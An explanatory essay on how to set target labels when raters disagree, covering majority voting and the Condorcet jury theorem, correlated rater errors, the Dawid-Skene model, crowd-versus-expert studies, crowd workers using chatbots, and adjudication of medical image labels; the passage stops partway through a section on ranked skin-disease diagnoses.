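# Many raters or one expert: how to set the target label when people disagree

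## What a label can aim at, and what voting can recover

Machine-learning classifiers learn from examples that people have already classified. A spam filter, for example, learns from messages marked as spam or not spam. The mark is the item's label, and the person who supplies it is a rater. Developers also test the system against labelled items, so the labels affect both what it learns and how good it appears to be. In most datasets, each item has a single label, called the gold label, which developers treat as correct. That label may be one expert's judgement or the outcome of a vote among many raters, and a project with a limited budget often has to choose between the two.

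The choice matters little when everyone agrees. In *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) writes that one gold label makes sense for whether a photograph contains a bird, but often not for whether a comment is toxic. Suppose a dataset allows only one label per comment, and a reader of a news site posts "Nobody wants to hear from your kind" under an article on immigration. A moderator with years of experience on the site marks the comment as not toxic, but six of ten raters without special training mark it as toxic.

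### Why raters disagree

The six-to-four split could have several causes. A rater may have made an error, such as misreading the comment or clicking the wrong button. The comment may be ambiguous, because "your kind" could mean an ethnic group or the supporters of a party, and a rater who sees it without the rest of the thread cannot tell which. Or the raters may all read the comment the same way but differ in their values, with some considering any attempt to silence a person toxic and others keeping the word for slurs and threats.

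*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) makes finer distinctions, separating five sources of trouble: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the identity of the rater. It derives them from a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. The paper keeps them apart because problems that look alike in the finished labels need different repairs. Attention checks may catch a misclick, and showing raters the whole thread may settle what "your kind" refers to, but neither will resolve a disagreement about what counts as toxic.

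It is an open question how much disagreement is noise. Plank uses "error" only for slips such as lapses of attention, and cites work on sentence interpretation in which at least 20% of the data had more than one defensible answer. But raters also contradict themselves. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, cites a study in which raters gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Differences in values between people cannot explain that. The survey also separates random from systematic variation. This matters for voting because random slips tend to cancel when votes are added up, while systematic differences remain however many votes are counted.

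### Four targets

Whether the moderator or the ten raters gave the better label depends on what the dataset's makers want it to capture. They may want a hidden fact, such as what the writer meant by "your kind" or, in medicine, whether a biopsy would find cancer. The moderator's judgement and the raters' vote are then both evidence, and the better source is the one that matches the fact more often. The makers may instead want the label to reflect an expert standard, such as whether the comment breaks the site's rules as trained moderators apply them. The moderator then starts with a large advantage, and six lay votes against her may show only that lay readers do not know the rules.

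If the target is the most common opinion among the site's readers, the ten raters are a better guide than the moderator, provided that they resemble those readers. They are a small sample of the right population, while the moderator is only one reader, and an unusual one. Finally, the target can be the distribution of opinion, meaning the share of readers who would call the comment toxic. No single label can express that share, so the dataset has to keep the 60% itself as a soft label. With ten raters, the margin of error on the share is about 30 percentage points either way.

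One set of labels can be better than another only relative to a target, and studies often leave the target implicit. Harvey and colleagues note that gold labels are often expert labels, that some researchers call labels aggregated from votes "silver" labels, and that the ground truth behind either may be unknown, contested or non-existent. A researcher who scores a crowd against an expert's gold labels has chosen the expert standard as the target, while one who scores an expert against the majority of a hundred raters has chosen the most common opinion. The same labels could be better by the first standard and worse by the second.

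### Expertise and number

Labels can come from one expert, several experts, one non-expert or many non-experts, and studies differ in which of these they compare. Comparing one expert with one non-expert shows the effect of expertise, while comparing one non-expert with ten shows the effect of number. Many studies compare a single expert with the pooled answer of a crowd, which changes both at once. If the crowd does better, we can't tell whether its members are as good as the expert or whether ten mediocre votes beat one good one. Three experts might also have done better than both.

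### The Condorcet jury theorem

What number alone can achieve has an exact answer under idealised conditions. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published it in 1785. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that each of n raters (n being odd, to avoid ties) picks the correct one with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is then

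$$P_{\text{maj}} = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^{k} (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the chance that exactly k raters are right, and the sum runs over every k large enough to form a majority. As n grows, the sum rises towards 1 if p is above one half and falls towards 0 if p is below it.

| Each rater is right | 1 rater | 5 raters | 11 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 40% | 32% | 25% |
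| 60% of the time | 60% | 68% | 75% |
| 70% of the time | 70% | 84% | 92% |
| 85% of the time | 85% | 97% | 99.7% |

Adding two raters to a panel can change the majority label only if the panel was split by one vote. In that case, if each rater is right with probability p, the new raters turn a wrong majority into a right one with probability (1−p)p² and a right majority into a wrong one with probability p(1−p)². The first change is more likely than the second exactly when p exceeds one half.

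The table also shows the problem with mixed comparisons. One expert who is right 85% of the time is about as accurate as a majority vote of five non-experts who are each right 70% of the time, which is correct 84% of the time. A study that compared only these two would report that a small crowd matches an expert, but a majority vote of five such experts would be correct 97% of the time.

These figures are averages over many items, but a user of the labels usually has one particular vote to interpret. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) shows that a majority that leads by d votes is right with probability 1/(1+(q/p)^d), where p is the probability that each voter is right and q is 1−p. The result depends only on the margin, so at p = 0.7 a lead of two votes gives 84.5%, whether the count is 8–6 or, as with the comment about "your kind", 6–4. That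 figure assumes both answers were equally likely before the vote. If only one comment in ten is toxic, the same 6–4 vote for "toxic" gives a probability of about 38% that the comment is toxic.

The formula also requires a value for p, which the result of a single vote is not enough to determine. The political theorist Goodin points out that a 60 to 40 split in a large electorate fits an average competence of 0.60 or 0.40 equally well, and in the second case the majority is wrong. Telling the two cases apart requires an outside check, such as a subset of items with known answers.

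### What the theorem assumes

*Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the assumptions of the original theorem: voters are equally competent, each is more likely to be right than wrong, they act independently, and each picks exactly one of two options. The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) treats as the central philosophical commitment of the approach. The correct answer must not depend on the group's size, discussion or vote, and judgements of taste may have no such answer.

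A hidden fact and an expert standard with settled rules both meet that condition. The most common opinion does too, because what most readers think is a fact about the readership, fixed before anyone recruits a rater. A randomly chosen reader matches it with a probability equal to the majority's share. If readers split 55 to 45, p is 0.55, and a majority vote of eleven raters matches the majority opinion only 63% of the time. The theorem doesn't help when the label should record the distribution of opinion, because a majority vote discards that distribution.

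The competence assumption fails when an item misleads most people. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) describes a standard way for this to happen in majority voting, where the object is so complex that most raters misjudge it and the real experts are a minority. The bottom of the scale in the table above then applies, and adding raters makes the label worse.

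Unequal competence causes a milder version of the same problem. If two raters who are right 60% of the time join an expert who is right 90% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time, because the two weaker raters can outvote the expert. Weighting the votes fixes this. For independent raters, the best weight is the logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability that the rater is right. The expert then outweighs five of the weaker raters together, but not six. In practice the organiser doesn't know these probabilities, so methods such as the Dawid-Skene model estimate each rater's error rates from the pattern of votes.

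Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy. Keeping raters apart at least helps by preventing them from copying one another. *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation* (2024) compared two ways of using several people to mark objects in remotely sensed images. In one, they worked separately and a majority vote settled the result. In the other, one person marked the image and others checked the work in turn. The separate raters produced more accurate labels because reviewers tended to leave in or add marks where there was no object. The two methods did not differ on missed objects.

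That second result is consistent with the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which warns against assuming that separate voters are statistically independent. People who never meet may still have the same evidence, share a language and its concepts, or work under the same distracting conditions. Ten raters who see "your kind" without the thread all lack the same information. If one guesses the meaning wrongly, the others are more likely to have done so too.

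### The cost of shared error

The loss from such common causes has a simple measure. Let r be the average correlation between two raters' errors: zero if they err independently, one if they always err on the same items. If a single vote has variance v, the average of n votes has variance v(1+(n−1)r)/n. A panel of m independent raters would have variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of raters:

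$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

At r = 0.3, ten raters are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones. Adding more raters raises that number toward a limit of 1/r, or about 3.3. *Odds Law* (2026) derives the same limit and notes that at a correlation of 0.1, a committee of a thousand does about as well as ten independent voters. Before this idea was applied to labels, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and called the upper limits "remarkably low".

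*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates the accuracy of a majority vote by substituting the effective number for n in a normal approximation. If each rater is right 70% of the time, ten independent raters reach about 90% accuracy. With r = 0.3, the approximation gives about 76% for ten raters and about 79% for an unlimited crowd, so raters of the same kind beyond the first handful add very little accuracy.

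The same correlation coefficient can arise in different ways, and one possible source is a small share of misleading items. Suppose that each rater is right 80% of the time on five items out of six, but only 20% of the time on the sixth, which is misleading. Each rater is then right 70% of the time overall, as in the table, and the correlation between raters' errors is about 0.24. A majority vote is right 79% of the time with five raters and 83% with eleven. Adding more raters barely helps after that, because a very large crowd gets nearly every ordinary item right and nearly every misleading one wrong, which leaves its accuracy at about five sixths.

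*NoiseBench* (2024) used labels from 47 crowd workers who marked the names of people, places and organisations in about 400 news articles, a task called named-entity labelling. A simple majority vote left a noise share of 36.6%. *NoiseBench* also built an ideal version, which took the correct label whenever any worker had supplied it, and this still left 15.3%. No method of counting or weighting votes could remove that part, because no worker had given the right label. For the other 21.3 percentage points, at least one worker had the right label but the majority vote didn't select it, so a better way of combining votes might recover some of these labels.

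*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated the effective number of independent votes for human raters and for language models on the same material. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding what one sentence implies about another, and each item had 100 human labels. Across three datasets, ten human labels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, while the judgments of nine language models from seven families were equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5. On the main dataset, the models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with about 94% expected from independent judges with the same individual error patterns.

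Kohli drew the ten human labels at random from each item's hundred, as if raters were interchangeable. The estimate therefore captures the effect of difficult items but misses whatever a particular group of ten people might have in common. The majority label among the hundred also served as the correct answer, so every minority reading of an ambiguous sentence counted as an error.

A majority vote can still improve accuracy when raters' errors are correlated. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) combined three automatic classifiers of speakers at council meetings, all running on the same underlying model. Between 24% and 30% of each classifier's errors were unique to that classifier, and the majority vote was 87.7% accurate, better than any of the three alone.

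### Three or more answers

Many labelling tasks offer more than two answers, so there may be no majority. If ten raters split four, three and three, the first answer has a plurality (more votes than any other) but not a majority. *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) extended the jury theorem to this case. If each rater votes independently and is more likely to choose the correct answer than any particular wrong one, the correct answer is the most likely plurality winner, even if each rater is right less than half the time. Its chance of winning approaches certainty as the number of raters grows.

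Plurality voting can need many voters to find the correct answer reliably. List and Goodin calculated the chance that the correct answer wins outright for several sets of voter probabilities. If each voter has a 40% chance of choosing the correct option and 35% and 25% chances of choosing the other two, the correct option wins 41% of the time with eleven voters, compared with 40% for a single voter. It wins 61% of the time with 51 voters and 97% with 1,001. If the probabilities are instead 50%, 30% and 20%, it wins 66% of the time with eleven voters and 94% with 51. The result depends on how much more likely voters are to choose the correct answer than its most popular rival. If they are more likely to choose the rival, adding voters makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

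Most democratic voting rules pick the same winner when there are two options, but with three or more, rules that use full rankings, such as the Borda count or Condorcet's method, may pick a different winner from plurality. List and Goodin calculate that the rules differ little in accuracy when there are more than about fifty voters, but labelling projects seldom have that many raters per item.

### Agreement corrected for chance

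Studies of labelling often report how often raters agree, but raw agreement can make raters look more consistent than they are. Two raters who each mark 90% of comments as harmless would agree on 82% of them by chance alone. Kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that could be achieved beyond chance, so 0 means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement. If the two raters agree on 88% of comments, kappa is 0.06/0.18, or 0.33.

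A high kappa does not make the labels right, because raters may agree by misunderstanding the concept in the same way, as Harvey and colleagues stress. Kappa can also be low on questions that are not matters of taste. Basile and colleagues cite values of 0.25 for grading ovarian cancer slides and 0.29 for detecting ischaemia, a shortage of blood supply, from recordings of brain activity.

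## Crowd workers measured against experts on five language tasks

Expert labels for large language datasets are expensive and slow to collect. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, tested a cheaper source, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone with an account can do small tasks for small payments. They bought 21,690 labels for $25.82 and compared them with existing reference labels, mostly from experts. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, credit the study with driving wide adoption of crowd labels in datasets used to train and test language systems.

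Snow and colleagues chose five tasks that they expected non-experts to learn easily. Ten workers labelled each item, and every label was either a multiple-choice answer or a number.

| Task | Items | Ten workers against the reference labels | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in headlines | 100 | correlation 0.69 | one expert: 0.60 |
| Similarity of two words | 30 | correlation 0.952 | ten people in an earlier study: 0.958 |
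| Textual entailment | 800 | 89.7% agreement | agreement among experts: 91% and 96% |
| Order of two events | 462 | 94% agreement | none for this version of the task |
| Meaning of "president" | 177 | 99.4% agreement | best automatic system: 98% |

### How many workers equal one expert

Of the five tasks, only the emotion task compares one expert, one non-expert and many non-experts on the same scale. Raters gave each headline a score from 0 to 100 for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise, and a further score for how positive or negative it was overall. Six experts had already rated the headlines. Averaged across the seven scales, Snow and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between one expert's scores and the average of the other five. A single worker's scores correlated with the experts' average at 0.43, but the average of four workers reached 0.61.

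That average hides large differences between emotions. Two workers were enough to match an expert on anger, disgust and sadness, but joy took seven and surprise nine. On fear, ten workers still fell short, scoring 0.689 against one expert's 0.711. A single worker scored 0.418, so about fifteen might have matched the expert if the score had kept rising as the usual formula for averages predicts.

Snow and colleagues' figures allow an estimate for the average of several experts, which they did not test. If all pairs of experts agreed equally well, the average of two experts would have correlated with the other experts at about 0.70, as high as the average of ten workers did. Two experts would have cost far more than the crowd, whose 7,000 emotion ratings cost $2 in total.

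### Agreement with experts as the measure of success

In the entailment task, workers decided whether one sentence follows from another. "Oil prices drop" follows from "Crude Oil Prices Slump", for example, but not from a report that a government plans to raise prices. The majority vote of ten workers matched the gold label on 89.7% of items, below the 91% and 96% agreement that earlier studies reported among experts on parts of the same dataset.

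In the word-sense task, workers read a paragraph containing the word "president" and chose whether it meant the head of a company, the head of a country other than the United States, or the US president. Their vote differed from the gold label on one of the 177 items. That item described an Egyptian president who planned to visit Libya, but the gold label identified him as the head of a company. Nine of the ten workers had rejected that reading. After Snow and colleagues corrected the label, the crowd's score was 100%.

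They could find this error because they had only one mismatch to inspect. On entailment, the vote differed from the gold label on about eighty items, and the paper describes no similar check. All of these items count as crowd errors, including any that the crowd labeled correctly. Because the study uses the expert standard as its target, workers can match the experts by this measure but can't beat them unless somebody finds a mistake in the gold label. On the emotion task, a group of workers could beat a single expert, but only by predicting the other experts' ratings more closely.

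Snow and colleagues also tested the labels by using them to train a simple program that predicted a headline's emotions from its words. They trained it on 100 headlines and tested it on 900 others against the experts' ratings. When it was trained on one expert's labels, its predictions had a correlation of 0.122 with the other experts' average. Training on one set of crowd labels raised the correlation to 0.137, and training on the average of ten sets raised it to 0.191. These correlations are all low, but on five of the seven scales, one set of crowd labels gave a higher correlation than one expert's labels.

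The paper suggests that a single set of crowd labels had the advantage because it came from several workers, whose habits partly cancel, whereas an expert who reads anger into everything passes that habit on to the program. If the advantage came from mixing raters, dividing the training set among several experts might have produced it too.

### Weighting raters by reliability

Some of the workers were much more accurate than others, and a small number of them did a large share of the work. A prolific but careless worker can therefore damage many items. Snow and colleagues corrected for this by giving each vote a weight based on the worker's record. For a question with the answers yes and no, the rule is

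$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{votes})}{P(\text{no}\mid\text{votes})}=\log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}+\sum_j \log\frac{P(y_j\mid\text{yes})}{P(y_j\mid\text{no})}$$

where $y_j$ is the vote of worker j. The first term on the right reflects how common each answer is, and each vote then adds or subtracts an amount that depends on who cast it. A worker who guesses at random adds nothing. One who is wrong more often than right has a negative weight, so the rule treats a yes from that worker as evidence for no.

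For a rater who is equally accurate on both answers, this is the log-odds weight from the earlier discussion of unequal competence. A rater who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, while five raters who are each right 60% of the time have a combined weight of 2.03. If all five disagree with the better rater, the better rater's answer has only a 54% chance of being correct, assuming that the raters' errors are independent and both answers were equally likely beforehand.

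Matching the better rater across a whole dataset takes many more people. If each rater is right 60% of the time, then by the formula behind the Condorcet jury theorem, the majority vote of 39 raters is correct on 89.8% of items and that of 41 raters on 90.3%, so at least 41 are needed. Six such raters can outweigh the better rater on a single item only if all six agree, which happens on about 5% of items.

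The rule also allows for raters whose accuracy can differ between the two answers. For example, a rater might say yes to 95% of true entailments but also to 40% of false ones. A yes from this rater is only weak evidence, so it has a weight of 0.87, while a no has a weight of 2.48 in the other direction.

Weighting raised accuracy by 4.0 percentage points on entailment, averaged over panels of two to ten workers, and by 3.4 points on the order of events. A similar correction for the numerical emotion scores added only 0.6%. In the test, the weights for each item came from expert labels on 95% of the dataset, although the paper presents the method as needing a small amount of expert-labelled data. A project with expert labels for only a few items would estimate the weights less accurately and might gain less.

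### The Dawid-Skene model

The statisticians Dawid and Skene had shown in 1979 how to estimate raters' reliability without gold labels. Their model describes each rater with a confusion matrix, a table that gives, for each true answer, the probability that the rater will choose each possible answer. With two answers, the matrix contains the two rates from the example above (95% and 40%) and their complements.

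Estimating these matrices looks circular. The true labels would reveal how accurate each rater is, and the raters' accuracy would help to identify the true labels, but neither is known. The model starts with a guess and improves the two in turn. The guess is usually the vote itself: if seven of ten raters say yes, the item starts with a 70% probability of yes. The model then treats these probabilities as if they were correct and works out each rater's confusion matrix, along with how common each answer is. Next it uses the matrices to weight the votes and calculate new probabilities for every item. It repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. In symbols,

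$$\pi^{(j)}_{kl}=\frac{\sum_i T_{ik}\,[\,y_{ij}=l\,]}{\sum_i T_{ik}},\qquad T_{ik}\propto p_k\prod_j \pi^{(j)}_{k,\,y_{ij}}$$

$T_{ik}$ is the current probability that k is the true answer to item i, $p_k$ is the overall frequency of answer k, and $y_{ij}$ is rater j's answer to item i. The bracket equals 1 when that answer was l and 0 otherwise. The matrix entry $\pi^{(j)}_{kl}$ is the estimated probability that rater j answers l when the truth is k, and its sums run over the items that rater j labelled. The second formula is the weighted vote from the previous section, written with products instead of logarithms.

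This procedure can let an expert's label prevail even when most of the crowd disagrees. If the crowd is right on most items, the expert will agree with the estimated answers more often than the other raters do, so the expert's labels will gain weight and begin to decide some of the close votes.

However, it depends on the crowd being right more often than not. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, note that in some closely related models, reversing every label and treating every good rater as a bad one explains the votes equally well. They avoid this reversed solution by starting from the majority vote, which should work unless more than half of the labels are wrong.

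### What happens to a sincere minority

The model assumes that each item has one true answer and that raters err independently. According to Xu and Jurgens, such models attribute disagreement to unreliable raters rather than ambiguous items. They treat a rater who disagrees for a good reason the same as a careless one.

Suppose ten raters each label the same 100 comments as toxic or not toxic. Forty comments contain slurs, forty are harmless, and twenty tell somebody to be quiet without using a slur. Seven raters consider that last group toxic and three do not, and all ten apply their own definitions without error. Each of the twenty comments therefore gets 70% of the votes for "toxic", but after one round of estimation the Dawid-Skene model puts the probability that it is toxic above 99.99%. The model then estimates that the seven raters make no errors and that the other three miss a third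 of all toxic comments.

The model counts the seven matching votes as separate evidence, although they all follow from one shared definition. The confusion matrix records how often a rater departs from the estimated truth, but not on which comments, so it can't distinguish the three raters from careless ones who miss a third of toxic comments at random. The three raters' votes also get less weight on every other comment, including any that they understand better than the majority does.

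Whether this is a fault depends on the target. If the site's rules forbid telling people to be quiet, the three are misapplying them and deserve less weight. If the label should record the distribution of opinion, the plain vote gave the right answer of 70% and the model has replaced it with near certainty. Wullschleger and colleagues warn that estimates of rater ability may be biased against people who hold valid minority views. Some newer models, covered later in the discussion of toxicity, estimate a separate label for each group of raters.

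### Does it still beat a plain vote?

Wullschleger and colleagues compared the Dawid-Skene model with plain voting on six datasets that have both crowd labels and independently confirmed answers. They scored the results by F1, which penalizes both missed items and false alarms and equals 1 for perfect labels. The entailment dataset appears to be the one Snow and colleagues collected.

| Dataset | Labels per item | Plain vote | Dawid-Skene |
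|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of look-alike animals | 5 | 0.812 | 0.843 |
| Music genres | 4 | 0.694 | 0.771 |
| Positive and negative film reviews | 6 | 0.889 | 0.915 |
| Textual entailment | 10 | 0.917 | 0.929 |
| Everyday photographs (CIFAR-10H) | 51 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Everyday photographs (CIFAR-10N) | 3 | 0.912 | 0.908 |

The model was clearly better than the majority vote on the first three datasets. The differences on entailment and CIFAR-10H were within the margin of error, and on CIFAR-10N the model did slightly worse. The gain was largest for music, where the average rater was right 73% of the time but the majority vote only 70%, possibly because the people who gave most of the labels were among the less accurate. CIFAR-10H has 51 labels per photograph, so a plain vote leaves almost no errors to correct. The loss on CIFAR-10N may come from too little data, because the model has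 to estimate a ten-by-ten matrix for each rater from about 200 labels.

Simulations produce larger gains. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) gave each product three, five or seven simulated votes and found the Dawid-Skene model six to seven percentage points more accurate than a majority vote. The advantage shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 points when the simulation left out raters who were deliberately wrong. Simulated raters err independently, as the model assumes, so the gains may be smaller with real crowds.

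Under some conditions, it is also impossible for any weighting scheme to improve on a plain vote. In *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025) consider questions with two answers and raters who are all equally accurate on both. They prove that the majority vote is then the best possible method if the rarer answer's share of the items exceeds the raters' error rate. If raters are right 70% of the time, the rarer answer must account for more than 30% of items. Below that share, a one-vote majority for the rarer answer is too little evidence to outweigh its rarity. On a real dataset with a 78–22 split, plain voting was 74.0% accurate, compared with 78.4% for a method that accounted for the answers' frequencies and the raters' average error rates.

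Better labels do not guarantee a better system either. Wullschleger and colleagues trained a classifier on the entailment data, and it scored 0.682 with plain-vote labels, 0.680 with Dawid-Skene labels and 0.677 with the correct labels. These differences are well within the variation between training runs.

### Workers who use language models

Snow and colleagues could assume that ten accounts meant roughly ten human opinions, but workers can now paste a question into a chatbot and return its answer. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025 and recorded when participants copied and pasted text. They suspected participants of using a language model if they copied questions and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted it. This applied to 8% of the 50 participants on Prolific,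 a platform popular with academic researchers, and 83.7% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk.

Those figures come from small samples and have not been independently confirmed, but the difference between the platforms is too large to be due to chance. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together. The suspected participants' answers to an open question resembled one another more than the other participants' answers did.

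Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 100 people who had used crowd workers to collect written answers, and 44 said they had seen answers produced by language models. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% said so. Many relied on clues such as writing style, so the count includes suspicions and probably misses workers who used models carefully enough to avoid notice.

Both studies concern written answers, while Snow's workers chose from a list or gave a number. The evidence on multiple-choice questions is indirect. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected users of language models got a simple comprehension question right 67.4% of the time, compared with 90.9% for everyone else. All three chatbots they tested answered it correctly, so Xu and Malkin suggest that some participants used a model for the writing and clicked through the rest carelessly. Labels from such workers would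 contain ordinary errors of inattention, and weighting can reduce their effect.

Workers who do take their labels from a chatbot cause a different problem. If six out of ten paste every item into the same model and all get the same answers, the majority vote repeats the model's answers. The Dawid-Skene model would make this worse by assigning high reliability to those six and low reliability to the four who read the items themselves. The labels might still be good if the target is a hidden fact and the chatbot is accurate. But if the target is the opinion of a human population, researchers have to check who is answering before they apply any method of counting the votes.

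## Medical images: majority vote, panel discussion and ranked diagnoses

Doctors who label medical images disagree too, even when they all specialise in the disease. When every rater is an expert, a study can show the benefit of having more raters separately from the benefit of expertise. It can also compare ways of settling disagreements, including discussion, since three doctors can discuss a case more easily than ten strangers on Mechanical Turk.

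In medicine the target is usually a fact that can't be observed directly. Confirming it may take a biopsy or a further scan, which many patients never have, so researchers often use other doctors' judgement as a substitute when they score doctors and AI systems.

### Grading photographs of the retina

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina from diabetes and a leading cause of vision loss. Doctors look for it in photographs of the back of the eye and grade it as absent, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. Some signs are tiny, such as microaneurysms, which are bulges in the blood vessels.

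In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists graded 1,958 photographs separately. They then discussed every photograph they had disagreed on until they reached a consensus, a form of adjudication. Three other ophthalmologists graded the same photographs without discussing them.

The table compares each grader's individual grades with the specialists' consensus. Sensitivity is the share of moderate or worse cases that a grader caught, and specificity is the share of the remaining photographs that the grader placed below moderate. The kappa is weighted by the square of the distance between two grades, so a two-step error counts four times as much as a one-step error.

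| Grader | Weighted kappa | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ophthalmologists (range of three) | 0.80–0.84 | 74.9–76.4% | 97.5–99.1% |
| Majority of the three ophthalmologists | 0.87 | 83.8% | 98.1% |
| Specialist A | 0.82 | 74.6% | 99.1% |
| Specialist B | 0.80 | 74.4% | 99.3% |
| Specialist C | 0.91 | 82.1% | 99.3% |
| Majority of the three specialists | 0.91 | 88.1% | 99.4% |

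Voting raised sensitivity in both groups. Three ophthalmologists voting together caught more disease than any single retina specialist, with slightly more false alarms. The comparison favors the specialists, because their own discussion produced the consensus used as the correct answer.

### What the vote missed

The specialists' majority vote missed 25 of the 210 photographs that their discussion classed as moderate or worse. In 22 of them, the majority had recorded no retinopathy. When mild cases are included, the majority had graded 80 photographs as healthy that the panel later agreed showed disease. Discussion changed 113 grades in total and raised 97 of them.

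The panel discussed only photographs on which its members had disagreed, so in each of those 80, one specialist had presumably recorded some disease and been outvoted two to one. The specialists rarely reported moderate disease where the consensus found less, but each missed 18% to 26% of the cases the consensus graded as moderate. A report of disease was therefore much stronger evidence than a report of none, but a majority vote gives the two equal weight.

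Applying the weighting rule from the discussion of crowd workers shows how much evidence a majority vote discards. About 12% of the photographs showed moderate or worse disease. If the specialists err independently, a photograph that only one of them rates as moderate or worse has a 34% to 50% chance of showing disease at that level, depending on which specialist gave that rating. A majority vote records every such photograph as negative. In a panel discussion, the specialist who saw a microaneurysm can point to it, and the other two can look again.

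When Krause and colleagues pooled the votes of all six doctors, the majority caught 178 of the 210 cases, seven fewer than the three specialists alone.

A retina specialist also reviewed the 193 photographs on which the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the consensus and assigned each disagreement a likely cause. Missed microaneurysms accounted for 36%, and nearly all of these grades were too low. Another 20% came from artefacts such as dust on the lens, which usually made the grade too high. Dust on one camera's lens appears in many photographs, so it can cause the same mistake repeatedly. In 16%, the dispute was whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage, which can determine whether the disease is graded mild or moderate.

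Some of the specialists' disagreements were about the grading criteria rather than what they could see in the photographs. When they looked for swelling in the centre of the retina, some counted fatty deposits up to two disc diameters from the centre, although the protocol set the limit at one. The grading scale also left some cases unclear, such as photographs with numerous haemorrhages. The panel agreed on more precise definitions, which resolved many of the disagreements.

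To that extent, discussion changed the target label. The ophthalmologists had not taken part in these sessions, so some of their "errors" may be reasonable readings of the original scale. The specialists said they had worked more precisely than is usual in everyday practice.

### Does a panel follow its most confident member?

Three doctors may also reach a consensus because two of them give in to the most senior or confident, so the label reflects one opinion even though the project paid for three. Krause and colleagues do not report who persuaded whom. Specialist C's first grades were the closest to the consensus, which could mean that C was the most accurate or the most influential.

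The panel can't simply have adopted one member's first grades, because all three specialists ended up accepting disease that they had overlooked or graded too low. Specialist C had initially missed about 38 of the 210 cases of moderate or worse disease, and A and B had each missed more than 50. A dominant member could still have changed their own grades on a second look and led the others to agree. A forceful doctor who tends to grade high would also produce a consensus that mostly raises grades.

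A second panel could help show whether influence matters more than evidence by discussing the same photographs without knowing the first panel's conclusions. If it does, the two panels should often disagree on the disputed cases. Krause and colleagues suggest comparing adjudication groups in future work.

Many projects skip the discussion and let a third, usually more senior, doctor decide when two graders disagree. For a yes-or-no question, this gives the same result as a three-way vote if the third doctor judges the image independently. It costs less because the third doctor sees only the disputed images. It is more accurate than a vote only if that doctor is better than the others or has more information.

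Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* that the arbiter's label is one more expert opinion, since a different arbiter might have chosen differently. A panel's consensus deserves some of the same caution, but if the project keeps the grades given before the discussion, users can at least see which labels the panel had to discuss.

### A small adjudicated set

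Adjudicating a whole training set would be very expensive. Krause and colleagues trained a neural network on about 1.67 million photographs with ordinary labels and used only 3,737 adjudicated ones to choose settings such as image size and network design. Against the consensus labels, the new network had an AUC of 0.986 for moderate or worse disease, compared with 0.942 for its predecessor. AUC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one.

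Krause and colleagues say the small adjudicated set contributed significantly to this improvement. But the new network also had more training photographs, larger images and a newer design, and it combined the predictions of ten separately trained models. Krause and colleagues report no version tuned on majority votes instead, so the contribution of adjudication is unknown.

More direct evidence shows that adjudicated labels change the result of a test. For mild or worse disease, larger images improved the AUC by only about 0.01 when measured against the specialists' majority vote, but from 0.952 to 0.984 when measured against their consensus. A microaneurysm may fill one pixel or less in the small images, compared with about seven in the largest. A network that detects more microaneurysms will find some that the majority missed, and a test based on the majority vote counts these as false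 alarms.

This explanation is plausible, but the pattern did not hold for moderate or worse disease, where larger images alone raised the AUC by 0.026 when measured against the majority vote and by 0.018 when measured against the consensus.

### Combining ranked lists of diagnoses

A dermatologist looking at photographs of a rash often can't confidently name a single disease and instead gives a ranked list, called a differential diagnosis. The list can be enough to choose a treatment. If it contains eczema and psoriasis, a steroid cream may be a reasonable start for both. The doctor should be more careful if it contains eczema and tinea, a fungal infection that steroids can make worse.

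Liu, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases*, turned such lists into labels for testing and training a network. Three dermatologists reviewed each test case separately, and each gave up to three diagnoses, ranked by confidence on a scale from 1 to 5. A first-place diagnosis received a weight of 1, a second-place one 1/2 and a third-place one 1/3. Tied diagnoses split the weights of their places equally, so two tied for second received 0.42 each.

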